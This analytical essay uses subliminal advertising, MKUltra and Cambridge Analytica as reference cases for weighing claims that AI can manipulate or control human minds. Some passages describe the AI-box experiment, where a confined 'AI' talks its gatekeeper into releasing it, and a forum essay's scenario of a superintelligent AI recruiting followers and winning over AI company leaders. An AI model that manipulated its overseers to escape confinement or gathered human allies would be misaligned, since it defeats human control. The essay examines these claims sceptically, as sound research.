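# Subliminal advertising, MKUltra and Havana syndrome as a guide to judging claims of AI mind control

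## What a mind-control claim is and how past cases set a prior

A mind-control claim is an assertion that some technique can change what people believe, feel or do without their consent. Over the past seventy years people have made such claims about hidden messages, drugs, hypnosis and microwave beams, and they now make them about artificial intelligence. Before seeing any data on whether an AI system can "hack" human minds, it is reasonable to start from how earlier claims turned out, provided they are similar enough to the new one.

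Three cases matter most. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that subliminal messages, flashed on a cinema screen too briefly for the audience to report seeing them, had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted that he had too little data to draw any conclusion. MKUltra was a secret programme, begun in 1953, in which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for experiments with LSD, other drugs and hypnosis, some of them on people who did not know they were subjects. The agency hoped to learn how to extract secrets and direct behaviour. It destroyed most of the files in 1973. Havana syndrome is the popular name for the sudden headaches, dizziness and strange sounds that American officials began to report in Cuba in 2016. Some investigators attributed them to a foreign weapon emitting pulsed microwaves. In June 2026 the US government withdrew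 its official finding against foreign attacks, and the cause is still in dispute.

### Influence, disruption and control

People may mean different things by "mind control," and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

An influence claim is the claim that a technique shifts some people's beliefs or choices by a measurable amount. A supermarket manager who says that chocolate sells better next to the till is making one. Suppose 5 customers in 100 bought a bar when the chocolate was at the back of the shop, and 8 in 100 buy one now. The effect is real and worth money, but 92 customers in 100 still don't buy a bar, and the manager cannot tell which of the 8 would have bought one anyway. The manager can detect the effect only by comparing sales under the two arrangements.

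A disruption claim is the claim that a technique injures, confuses or deranges a person without directing what they do. A car alarm that sounds all night leaves residents exhausted and short-tempered, but it does not steer them towards a particular opinion or purchase. To establish disruption, an investigator has to show the harm and trace it to its cause, but does not have to show what the victims went on to believe.

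A control claim is the claim that a technique reliably makes a chosen person believe or do what the operator wants, against their will or without their knowledge. A fortune-teller who sells a love potion makes a control claim, because the potion will supposedly make anyone the buyer names fall in love, whatever that person felt before. To meet this definition, the operator has to choose the target and the outcome in advance and then succeed most of the time. A potion that worked on 3 people in 100 would be a remarkable discovery, but it would count as influence rather than control.

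Good evidence that someone can control people would also show that they can influence them, but evidence of influence doesn't establish control. Evidence of disruption gives little support to control either, since a blow to the head can derange a person without putting any particular idea in their mind. Havana syndrome therefore has only a narrow bearing on claims about AI. The officials alleged an injury, and did not claim that a beam had planted an opinion in a diplomat or made one sign a document. Proving the microwave theory would strengthen the case that hidden technology can disrupt people, but would barely change the case that it can control them.

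People ordinarily talk about brainwashing without drawing these distinctions. In *The Instability of Truth* (2025), Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, groups the treatment of American prisoners in the Korean War with the "soft" brainwashing of social media. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Brainwashing?*, she named the common thread as coercion combined with persuasion. She coined "hyper-persuasion" for the highly targeted techniques of modern media, among which she counts AI companions. Her Korean case does involve a control claim. When 21 American prisoners announced that they would rather stay in China than go home, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, declared that they had been converted against their will. Scrolling through bad news is different because nobody has picked out the person scrolling or decided what she should believe. On the definitions above, it is influence,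 perhaps with some disruption. The resemblance Lemov sees may be real, but the effects of a prison camp are poor evidence of how much a phone can change its owner's mind.

### Who has claimed what about AI

The claim that an AI could control people's minds is more than twenty years old. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing with people who thought engineers could make a dangerous AI safe by confining it to a computer and letting it communicate with its makers only by text. He replied that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". To make his case, he proposed a role-play called the AI-box experiment. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it and who wins a small sum by refusing to the end. They type to each other for at least two hours.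 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the second game. The gatekeeper has to decide, really and voluntarily, to open the box, so tricking him into typing the right words does not count. The AI player may promise anything inside the fiction but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may answer with logic, bad logic or flat refusal, and may drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking. If the AI player wins, a chosen person who had resolved beforehand to refuse does what the operator wants, which makes this a control claim in the full sense.

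The games are thin evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A human played the AI, so applying the results to machines requires the further argument that a superhuman mind would do better still. The players also agree never to reveal what they said because, according to Yudkowsky, a sceptic who read the conversation would simply insist that it would not have worked on him. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to irresistible pressure or to a decent argument about an imaginary situation in which little was at stake. The games do still weaken the claim that a person can always just say no.

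The next wave of claims came in 2023, after chatbots had reached the public. That March, Fortune (2023) reported, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and his co-writers warned that a machine with a mastery of language could "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". A month later, Harari's *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* claimed that this had already happened. By "operating system" he meant language, which people use to create laws, money and religions. He argued that a chatbot could refine its political messages while a human opponent wasted hours trying to persuade it. It could also build false intimacy with millions of users and exploit their affection at election time, or become the only adviser people consult about everything. His most concrete example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after announcing in 2022 that the company's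 chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

Despite the talk of hacking, this is mostly a claim about influence over whole societies. Harari wrote that an AI "stands a good chance of influencing us", which is much weaker than saying it could reliably command us. He went further when he imagined humanity trapped behind a curtain of illusions that it could neither tear away nor notice, but even there, no operator chooses a person and a belief for them to hold. Lemoine's story also fits the milder reading, since he became convinced of something, and suffered greatly for it, without anyone at Google wanting him to believe it.

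In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. The phrase only compares AI with human persuaders and doesn't imply control. Even good canvassers are turned away at most doors, so an AI could be more persuasive than any human and still fail with most of the people it talked to. Two years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that events had proved Altman right.

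In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that psychosis linked to chatbots was "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", which is a modest disruption claim. He was more scared of a single model, in conversation with the whole world, that "subtly convinces you of something" with no intention behind it. This would be influence on an enormous scale, but not control, because nobody would have chosen the belief. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. How easily people are persuaded matters for setting a prior, because someone who thinks adults rarely change their minds will start from a low estimate for any technique that works through words.

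Other statements from this period use the language of attack without making clear what the attack achieves. In August 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built the chatbot Grok, wrote that AI was "obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system". In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to defeat it with a single blow, and the limbic system is the part of the brain popularly associated with emotion. Musk added that AI would raise the birth rate and that "we're gonna program it that way". The first remark sounds like a claim about disruption, but the second sounds like an operator steering a population, and the news site Futurism could not work out which he intended. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, uses the phrase "brute-force attacks on the human mind" for older methods of finding out which messages work by trial and error on whole populations. He expects AI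 systems that predict for whom, when and why a message will work, which is an influence claim because it forecasts better-aimed advertising.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, made an explicit mind-control claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that much more powerful models, woven into people's daily lives for months or years, would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He warned that an unscrupulous leader could use them to secure loyalty, and that AI companies could brainwash their own customers, a line quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is a claim of mind control because an operator chooses the belief and the technique works on many or most of the people it is used on. It concerns future systems and long exposure, so failing to brainwash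 anyone in an afternoon with a present-day chatbot would not refute it. Amodei also considers the objection that societies might learn to immunise people against propaganda, and answers that the defenders would need AI about as powerful as the attackers'.

Amodei's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He cites "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot, as signs that present models already have a powerful psychological influence. They may well be, but a man who comes to believe he has discovered the secret of the universe has not adopted an ideology chosen for him by somebody else. Reports of this kind support a disruption claim, but the further claim that AI can bring people to "any desired ideology" needs separate evidence.

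A forum essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, takes the same step faster. It cites AI psychosis as clear evidence that existing AIs can hack humans, and concludes that a superintelligent AI would have little trouble recruiting hordes of followers. Part of the argument doesn't require mind control. An AI seeking human allies could approach thousands of people and keep those who responded, as cults and revolutionary parties have done, so a modest success rate would be enough. The essay then proposes that the AI could win over the leaders of the top AI companies. That is a control claim, because the targets are few and fixed in advance. The essay fairly reports a friend's objection that software can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas people notice strange events, adapt and push back.

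The best-supported of the recent claims is also one of the more limited. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarised a set of experiments under the heading that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the researchers came from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute. They measured how far participants' agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to charity. Both measure influence, and they leave open whether anyone can make a chosen person adopt a chosen belief.

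### Reference class, prior and likelihood ratio

Once a claim has a type, past cases of that type can serve as a reference class, a set of cases judged similar enough to the new one that their success rate is informative. That success rate is a natural source for the prior, which is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

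Take a gadget that clips onto a car's fuel line and, according to the seller, cuts petrol consumption by a tenth. Suppose that testers have examined 100 such gadgets over the years and found that 2 of them worked. (The numbers are invented.) The prior is then 2 per cent, or odds of 2 to 98. A neighbour who bought the gadget reports that it works. If it did, perhaps 80 per cent of buyers would report as much. If it did not, perhaps 40 per cent still would, because they have paid for it, expect a saving and drive more gently for a while. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, which is 2. The rule for combining the two figures is

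new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and it gives 4 to 98, or about 4 per cent. The neighbour is honest and has moved the estimate very little.

Now a laboratory runs the car on a test bench, with and without the gadget, and finds the promised saving. Suppose that such a test would find the saving 90 per cent of the time if the gadget worked and 3 per cent of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which raises the odds from 4:98 to 120:98, or a probability of about 55 per cent. This one good test raises the odds far more than the testimonial did, but the claim is still only slightly more likely than not because it started so low. Testimonials from ten more neighbours would not make up the difference, because the ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and these neighbours all read the same advertisement.

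The seller may object that his gadget belongs in a different reference class, the engine improvements that car makers have tried, and that 40 in 100 of those worked. Starting from 40 per cent, the same evidence from the neighbour and the test raises the probability that the gadget works to about 98 per cent. Since both sides accept that evidence, they disagree only about which past cases the gadget resembles.

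People often disagree about a mind-control claim because they compare it with different past cases. Someone who compares a new claim with Vicary's cinema story will start with a low prior, while someone who compares it with advertising in general, much of which does sell things, will start with a much higher one. Once a technique for changing minds or moods works dependably, people also tend to stop calling it mind control and call it marketing, propaganda or anaesthesia. A reference class of famous mind-control scandals will therefore contain too few successes and give a prior that is too low, at least for claims of influence and disruption.

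Testimony needs the same care as the neighbour's report. Altman, Musk and Amodei all sell AI, and calling a product frighteningly powerful also advertises it, so they might say so whether or not it was true. Amodei's warning counts for somewhat more, since he names companies like his own as a danger and asks for scrutiny of them. But all three were forecasting, and they move in the same circles, so their statements are not three independent pieces of evidence. Lemov's remark that "brainwashing erases itself" raises a harder problem. If people under control would deny it just as firmly as people who are free, then a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower the estimate that they are being controlled.

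## What sellers claimed: Vicary's cinema test and Cambridge Analytica

James Vicary announced his discovery on 12 September 1957, at a press conference he called to promote a new firm, the Subliminal Projection Company. Its product was a tachistoscope, a projector built for very brief flashes. According to *The Subliminal*, he had already drawn some attention by studying how often women blinked as they shopped, which he hoped would reveal their interest in the goods.

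Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, retells the claim from Charles Acland's history of the subject. Vicary said that for six weeks the device had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" over the films at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. He put the total audience at 45,699 and said that sales of Coca-Cola rose by 18.1 per cent and sales of popcorn by 57.5 per cent. The Wall Street Journal's report, which FDU Magazine reprints, put the popcorn figure at 57.7 per cent. A later article, *Does subliminal advertising actually work?*, swaps the figures for the two products.

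Vicary gave precise figures but almost none of the information a reader would need to interpret them. Saegert points out in *Advertising, Subliminal* that Vicary mentioned no comparison audience and no record of normal sales on days with similar weather and crowds. A hot spell or a popular film could have caused the extra drink sales. Vicary also didn't say whether the extra sales came from new customers or from the usual ones buying more.

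Even at face value, this was an influence claim. Vicary gave no baseline, but suppose that 20 in every 100 cinema-goers had bought popcorn before the test. A rise of 57.5 per cent would bring that to between 31 and 32, so more than two thirds of the audience would still have bought none, despite hundreds of commands to eat it. Vicary himself told Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), a trade magazine, that the messages reached only viewers who were psychologically receptive. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* records his view that they could only remind people, not make them do what they did not want to do.

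Vicary's critics took him to be claiming that he could control people, though nobody outside his company had yet seen any data. TIME wrote that customers had "obediently" trooped to the lobby, and called the technique "sly brainwashing". Senator Charles Potter of Michigan warned that teetotallers might find themselves wanting a particular brand of beer. Norman Cousins asked in the Saturday Review, which he edited, why a device that could sell popcorn could not also sell politicians, and recommended attaching it to the next nuclear bomb due for testing. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters.

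### The demonstrations of 1957 and 1958

Nobody ever saw the data. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation pressed Vicary for his results and a full account of his method, without success (Pratkanis, 1992, *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*). One of the most detailed descriptions of the experiment appeared in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for schoolchildren.

Vicary offered demonstrations instead. On 13 January 1958 he showed the process in Washington to the FCC and some members of Congress, and then to the press. The film carried the hidden message "Eat popcorn" and then "fight polio", and no observer saw a single flash, according to Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958). Senator Potter said he thought he wanted a hot dog. The advertising magazine Printer's Ink, quoted in First Things' *Eat Popcorn*, observed that the officials had gone to see something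 invisible, had not seen it, and seemed satisfied. Vicary wanted permission to use the technique on television. He proposed that stations announce it before and after each programme and show the message openly beforehand.

The flashes in Washington lasted a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as those Vicary said he had used in Fort Lee. FCC engineers had pointed out in November that television could not transmit anything as short as 1/3,000 of a second. Vicary replied that his company had solved the problem, but declined to say how. So even a genuine result from the cinema would have been little evidence that the service he was offering broadcasters worked. Vokey (2013) argues in *Subliminal Messages* that the original flashes were too short to have any effect, because people guessing whether a flash had appeared would have done no better than chance.

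Early in 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed a subliminal message 352 times during *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night programme, telling viewers to telephone. Telephone use did not rise, and nobody rang the station. Viewers who wrote in to guess the message all guessed wrong, but almost half of them said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty. Pratkanis counts close to 500 letters, while The Straight Dope reports thousands, including some from viewers who felt an urge to fetch a beer or go to the bathroom. Whichever count is right, the viewers were apparently responding to the popcorn story they had already heard.

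A similar thing happened in San Francisco that February, when about 300 broadcasters and advertising men watched a half-hour film containing a hidden advertisement for Coca-Cola. Asked to name the product, none of them named Coca-Cola, and their most common guesses were Chrysler cars and Wrigley's gum. Television Digest (1958) printed their answers to a questionnaire about how they felt: 74 felt like walking, 52 were anxious, 32 were thirsty and 8 felt like skating. A salesman could have presented the 32 thirsty viewers as a success by leaving out the other answers.

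Two other trials used better methods. Henry Link, president of the testing firm the Psychological Corporation, challenged Vicary to repeat his experiment under controlled conditions, with an independent research company in charge. Pratkanis reports that sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not change. Meanwhile, the television station WTWO in Bangor, Maine, flashed "WRITE W-TWO" during half of its film programmes, switching the days each week, to see whether more letters came in. This at least allowed a comparison, which the Fort Lee test had lacked. Broadcasting Telecasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that after two months the station's president could not yet tell whether the message had any effect.

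These trials were rough and could easily have missed a very small effect. WTWO's president, for example, would not have known if one extra viewer in a thousand had felt a faint wish to write to the station. But Vicary had claimed that popcorn sales rose by more than half, and an effect that large should have been hard to miss.

### What Vicary admitted

In 1962, after his company had dissolved and he had joined another firm, Vicary told Advertising Age that the company had done no research beyond what a patent application required. He said he had a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful", and should not have used it for promotion. He called the invention a gimmick. He guessed that all he had accomplished was to put a new word into common usage, and said the word was a poor choice for a man who chose names for a living.

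Later writers have often overstated this confession. Pratkanis writes that Vicary announced the study was a fabrication meant to save a failing business, Vokey writes that he admitted making the whole thing up, and Feldwick (2015), in a history of advertising theory, writes that he called it a hoax. In the words they quote, Vicary admits only that he had a little meaningless data. He could have got that from some sort of trial, though hardly from six weeks of testing on 45,699 people.

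Two incompatible stories circulate about the cinema's manager. In one, he told Motion Picture Daily that the experiment had made no difference to sales, which implies that there was an experiment. The other comes from Stuart Rogers, a psychology student at Hofstra College on Long Island in 1957. Rogers wrote decades later that he had gone to Fort Lee, where the manager told him that no such test had taken place. Feldwick gives a version in which the manager had never heard of Vicary, and adds that the cinema was too small for the numbers claimed. Vicary's total averages nearly 1,100 people a day over 42 days.

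The story may be older than Vicary's involvement. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestselling attack on the advertising industry published earlier in 1957, mentioned a newspaper report of split-second advertisements at a New Jersey cinema. According to an anonymous and unsourced account, *subliminal advertising* (2006), Packard tried to trace the cinema, but the newspaper told him its informants were unwilling to come forward. By that account, Vicary claimed a rumour as his own work.

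It is therefore unclear whether Vicary invented the test or exaggerated a tiny one, but the sales figures are worthless as evidence either way.

### How the belief outlived the retraction

The three big American television networks had barred subliminal advertising by January 1958, and the National Association of Broadcasters forbade it to its members that June. Britain and Australia banned it too. These bans do not necessarily show that the technique works. The Straight Dope's explanation for the American bans is that advertisers had seen the demonstrations fail and needed to repair their reputation after Packard's book, so they lost nothing by denouncing the method.

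Accounts of what the American government did are less consistent. Pratkanis writes that the FCC ruled that a station could lose its licence over subliminal messages. Vokey says the FCC passed no such regulation and argued that the matter belonged to the Federal Trade Commission. Appel, in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, agrees that the practice never became illegal in the United States, though the FCC did warn stations about their licences. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* dates the FCC's formal policy statement to 1974, twelve years after Vicary's admission. The statement followed an uproar over a television commercial for the game Husker-Do that flashed the words "get it" four times, for one frame each. Canada outlawed subliminal advertisements after the same commercial ran there. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also restricts subliminal techniques.

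Public belief grew over the same years. In a 1958 poll, nine months after the story broke, 41 per cent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising. By the early 1980s, 81 per cent had heard of it, and more than 68 per cent of those who had thought it sold products. That was roughly 55 per cent of everyone asked, two decades after Vicary had withdrawn his evidence. Many said they had learned about it at school or college.

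Some of their teachers were using the books of Wilson Bryan Key, a former professor at the University of Western Ontario. In *Subliminal Seduction* (1973) and three later books, Key argued that advertisers hid sexual words and images in photographs. His best-known example was a gin advertisement where he saw the letters S-E-X in the ice cubes. He reported showing it to more than a thousand people, 62 per cent of whom felt "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". Pratkanis asks how many would have felt that way about the same picture without the letters, which Key had not tested.

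The word "subliminal" fits Key's hidden images poorly, because they were not too faint or brief to perceive. People had overlooked them, and could see them once Key pointed them out. His shift from invisible flashes to unnoticed details made the theory almost impossible to refute, since a determined reader can find a suggestive shape in almost any photograph of ice. Vokey estimates that Key earned over $80,000 a year from lecturing alone, based on one university's fee of $2,000 and Key's own claim of about 40 lectures a year. In 1989 Key wrote that subliminal indoctrination might prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

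### Cambridge Analytica

The British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, founded in 2013, sold a more plausible product. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a New York audience in September 2016 that the firm held four or five thousand pieces of data on every adult in the United States and could predict each one's personality. It scored people on five traits that psychologists commonly use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A campaign could then fit its message to the voter. Nix said that to defend gun ownership, he would show an anxious and conscientious person a burglar breaking in, and show an agreeable traditionalist a father and son out shooting ducks.

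Some of Cambridge Analytica's data came from Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had run a personality quiz that collected information on the people who took it and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. When the Observer and the New York Times exposed the arrangement in March 2018, Christopher Wylie, a former employee, said that the firm had built models to target people's "inner demons". The firm closed within two months. It had obtained the data improperly, and much of the public took that as proof that the targeting had worked.

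A year before the scandal, Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim had already found reasons to doubt Cambridge Analytica when they interviewed its clients and rivals for the New York Times. Ted Cruz's presidential campaign had hired the firm, and in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. The firm's executives also conceded that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, the victory the firm was famous for. Kogan later told colleagues that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. He had good reason to play down what he had supplied, but his figure is consistent with the Cruz campaign's experience.

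The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, whose office enforces data protection law, conducted the fullest inquiry. Her staff seized the firm's computers and read its internal messages, and she reported the results in a letter to a parliamentary committee in October 2020. She wrote that the firm's methods were mostly well recognised and used commonly available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm also appeared to have exaggerated in claiming to have thousands of pieces of data per person. Some of its employees had doubted the accuracy of the work and worried that what the firm told outsiders didn't match what it was doing. Denham's findings undercut the claim that the firm had a special technique, but they don't show how many votes the advertisements changed, because her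 office was investigating the handling of data and ran no experiment on voters.

Other researchers have tested whether matching advertisements to personality works. The best-known evidence that it does is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. In one, for a beauty retailer, they wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and inferred women's personality types from the pages they had "liked". Women who saw the advertisement written for their type were about 50 per cent more likely to buy. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. A 50 per cent increase in such a low rate could be valuable to a retailer, even though almost everyone reached would still buy nothing.

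Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson questioned even that result in 2018. They objected that Facebook's software decides which users see an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw the matched and mismatched versions may therefore have differed from the start, and some of the extra sales may reflect Facebook's choice of audience.

Votes seem harder to influence than make-up purchases. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and found that the best estimate of its average effect on whom people chose in general elections was zero. The experiments covered all kinds of campaign contact, most of it not targeted by personality. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting more directly, using survey experiments to find out which political advertisement persuaded which sort of person. When every advertisement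 argued for the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by 70 per cent or more on average. However, the advantage showed up mainly on one of the two policies they tried, and targeting by several characteristics worked no better than targeting by one. On this evidence, a firm with thousands of data points on each voter would have had little use for most of them. All these experiments used ready-made advertisements, not messages that a language model composes for one reader.

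Cambridge Analytica's technique is therefore a more plausible means of influence than Vicary's, but nobody has shown that it could make a particular voter change sides.

### What a seller's claim can show

A seller may praise his product whether or not it works, so his actions after the announcement are better evidence. Vicary had a reason to keep his method secret while he applied for a patent, but a genuine rise of 57 per cent in popcorn sales would have been excellent advertising for his company, and a cinema chain could have repeated the test in a week. His continued silence is much easier to explain if he had nothing to show. Admissions against the speaker's own interest, such as Vicary's 1962 interview and the doubts that Cambridge Analytica's staff expressed to each other, also deserve more weight than boasts. A paying client's own check, like the one in Oklahoma, is better still.

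In both affairs, many hostile critics believed the seller's claims about his technique. In December 1957 Walter Weir, an advertising executive who thought the whole matter would pass, wrote in *Subliminal Projection* that the technique's promoters and the people horrified by it both assumed that enough weak impulses add up to a strong one. He called this unproved and pointed to mothers' experience of trying to get their children to bed by asking gently.

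Vicary and his critics both had reasons to present the device as powerful. He wanted advertisers to pay for it, and they wanted Congress to act against it. A report that he had probably exaggerated would have helped neither side. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, blames a fearful and paranoid intellectual climate for the intensity of the reaction, and Acland thinks that "subliminal" gave people a word for their unease about new media in general. Cousins had hedged by writing "if the device is successful", but Aldous Huxley, in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), was already picturing subliminal projectors in the schools and hospitals of a future dictatorship.

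The senators, the editors and Huxley added almost nothing to the evidence, because the sales figures that alarmed them all came from one press conference, just as the fuel gadget's buyers had all read the same advertisement. Repetition made the figures more familiar, and later sellers could cite them. Around 1990, when subliminal self-help tapes had become a $50 million industry, Pratkanis asked a manufacturer for evidence that his tapes worked. The manufacturer was surprised that a psychologist needed to ask, and referred him to Vicary's popcorn and Coke test.

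## What the CIA's own files show about MKUltra

Exaggeration helped Vicary find customers. The CIA had less to gain from fooling itself, because it wanted a way to control people for its own use and searched for one in secret for more than twenty years. It also had money, drugs, captive subjects and very few scruples, so its officers were as well placed as anyone in the 1950s to find out whether drugs and hypnosis could give one person command of another.

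### The prisoners in Korea

CIA officers feared that communist governments had already learned to control minds. In 1949 Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, confessed in court to absurd crimes. He later said "I had become a different person", a line Lemov recalled in her Harvard Gazette interview. During the Korean War, captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ weapons. The alarm peaked when the 21 American prisoners refused to go home. A reporter who had interviewed Chinese refugees introduced the word "brainwashing", and people soon used it so loosely that a CIA study, *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, criticized the way it was used.

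According to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, the CIA commissioned two Cornell doctors, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, to find out how communists interrogated and indoctrinated prisoners. They studied released prisoners, some of them for months. In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, Hinkle and Wolff (1956) reported that the methods were refinements of police practice, much of it older than the Russian Revolution, and that they had found no secret science.

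They described how the police isolated a prisoner and kept him cold, tired, hungry and uncertain for weeks, until he craved company. The interrogator, the only person he could talk to, approved of some answers, punished others and rejected one confession after another. Then he offered half-truths that the prisoner could accept as a way out. Chinese prisons more often put the prisoner in a crowded cell with six or eight others, who criticised him day and night until he satisfied them.

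These methods had real but inconsistent effects. In North Korea, interrogators accused 78 American airmen of germ warfare and tried to make them confess. They kept men in water-soaked holes, beat them and staged mock firing squads, and got confessions from 38 of them. The amount of brutality did not predict who would give in. Some men held out for months, while others gave in with hardly a threat. Hinkle and Wolff judged Chinese prison indoctrination "never more than partly effective", though it always had some effect. Most released prisoners returned to roughly their old beliefs within months.

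The apparent successes had unusual histories. The Western civilians who came out of Chinese prisons praising their captors had mostly sympathised with socialism for years, spoke fluent Chinese and had chosen to stay after the revolution. Few of the soldiers who refused to go home had any real interest in communism. They refused because other prisoners regarded most of them as informers and they expected to face charges in the United States.

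Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached similar conclusions in *Brainwashing* (1960). He found virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war but a great deal of collaboration, such as signing peace petitions and making broadcasts. Estimates of the share who collaborated ranged from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on what counted as collaboration. The camp authorities got this cooperation largely by breaking up friendships and chains of command. They removed the officers, recruited informers, withheld letters unless they contained bad news or were harmless, and rewarded helpful men with food and cigarettes.

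Schein thought that perhaps 50 Western civilians at most had gone through the full process in Chinese prisons, and several of them changed lastingly. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former prisoners in Hong Kong, also found that outcomes varied. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1989), first published in 1961, he sorted the former prisoners into the obviously confused, apparent converts and apparent resisters.

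Captors who completely controlled a prisoner's food, sleep and company could often make him say what they wanted. They could not count on this working with any particular prisoner, and it seldom changed what he believed after his release. Wolff had helped to establish this, yet he went on to run a foundation through which the CIA paid for experiments aimed at erasing people's minds.

### From BLUEBIRD to MKUltra

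The search had begun before the Korean War. On 20 April 1950 the CIA's director approved $65,515 for Project BLUEBIRD, which was to send out teams of a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a lie-detector operator to question defectors and agents under cover of an ordinary lie-detector test. The memo on the project is among more than 1,200 records that the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute at George Washington University, published with the company ProQuest.

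The CIA soon wanted full control over people's behavior as well as better interrogations. The Intercept's *U.S. Gov't Ran Experiments on Prisoners of War in U.S. Custody* (2026) quotes a list of questions that one official hoped to settle by experiment. They included whether the CIA could alter someone's personality, how long the change would last, and whether it could seize a person and, within an hour or two, "have him crash an airplane, wreck a train".

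The officials had little reason to think mind control was possible. In 1951 American, British and Canadian intelligence officers met and agreed that they had no conclusive evidence that either the Soviets or the West had made revolutionary progress. A year later, a memo to Allen Dulles, then the CIA's deputy director, read: "We cannot accept this lack of evidence as proof." The logic is fair, but a person who reasons this way can never find grounds to stop looking. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, recalled in 1983 that an investigation had found the Chinese and Korean techniques "not esoteric".

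Koreans were among the earliest subjects. John Marks, a former State Department official whose requests forced the release of the CIA's surviving files, described the tests in a 1979 book. A BLUEBIRD team in Japan gave four people mixtures of sedatives and stimulants, hoping to produce amnesia, and reported enough success to continue. Marks wrote that the team moved on to 25 North Korean prisoners of war in October 1950.

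Declassified notes of a 1951 meeting mention an Army project that used a lie-detector operator, psychiatrists and psychologists on Korean prisoners. The Intercept reported in April 2026 that such papers had confirmed, for the first time, experiments on Korean prisoners. In June it corrected its headline, because the Army's Operations Research Office, not the CIA, had run these tests. The papers confirm less than Marks described, and his book is still the evidence for the drug experiments.

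BLUEBIRD became ARTICHOKE in 1951. ARTICHOKE interrogators staged a medical setting so that the subject would accept a pill or an injection as treatment. Gottlieb told Senate investigators in 1975 that the aim was to catch a person "on his way down to the sleep stage" and question him while he was vulnerable. He found the medical pretence too cumbersome and wanted a technique that would work on someone who did not know anything was happening. In April 1953 Dulles, by then the director, authorised MKUltra, which grew to 149 subprojects at more than 80 institutions.

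### Two verdicts on ARTICHOKE

In 1952 the CIA's Security Office sent the director a report on two Russian agents, both suspected double agents. Its officers had staged a psychiatric examination, drugged and hypnotised the men, and made them regress as if to an earlier time in their lives. They said one man remembered nothing afterwards. They gave the other heavy doses of a barbiturate and a methamphetamine, "with outstanding success". The officers called the operations "entirely successful" and thought they had proved conclusively that the method worked.

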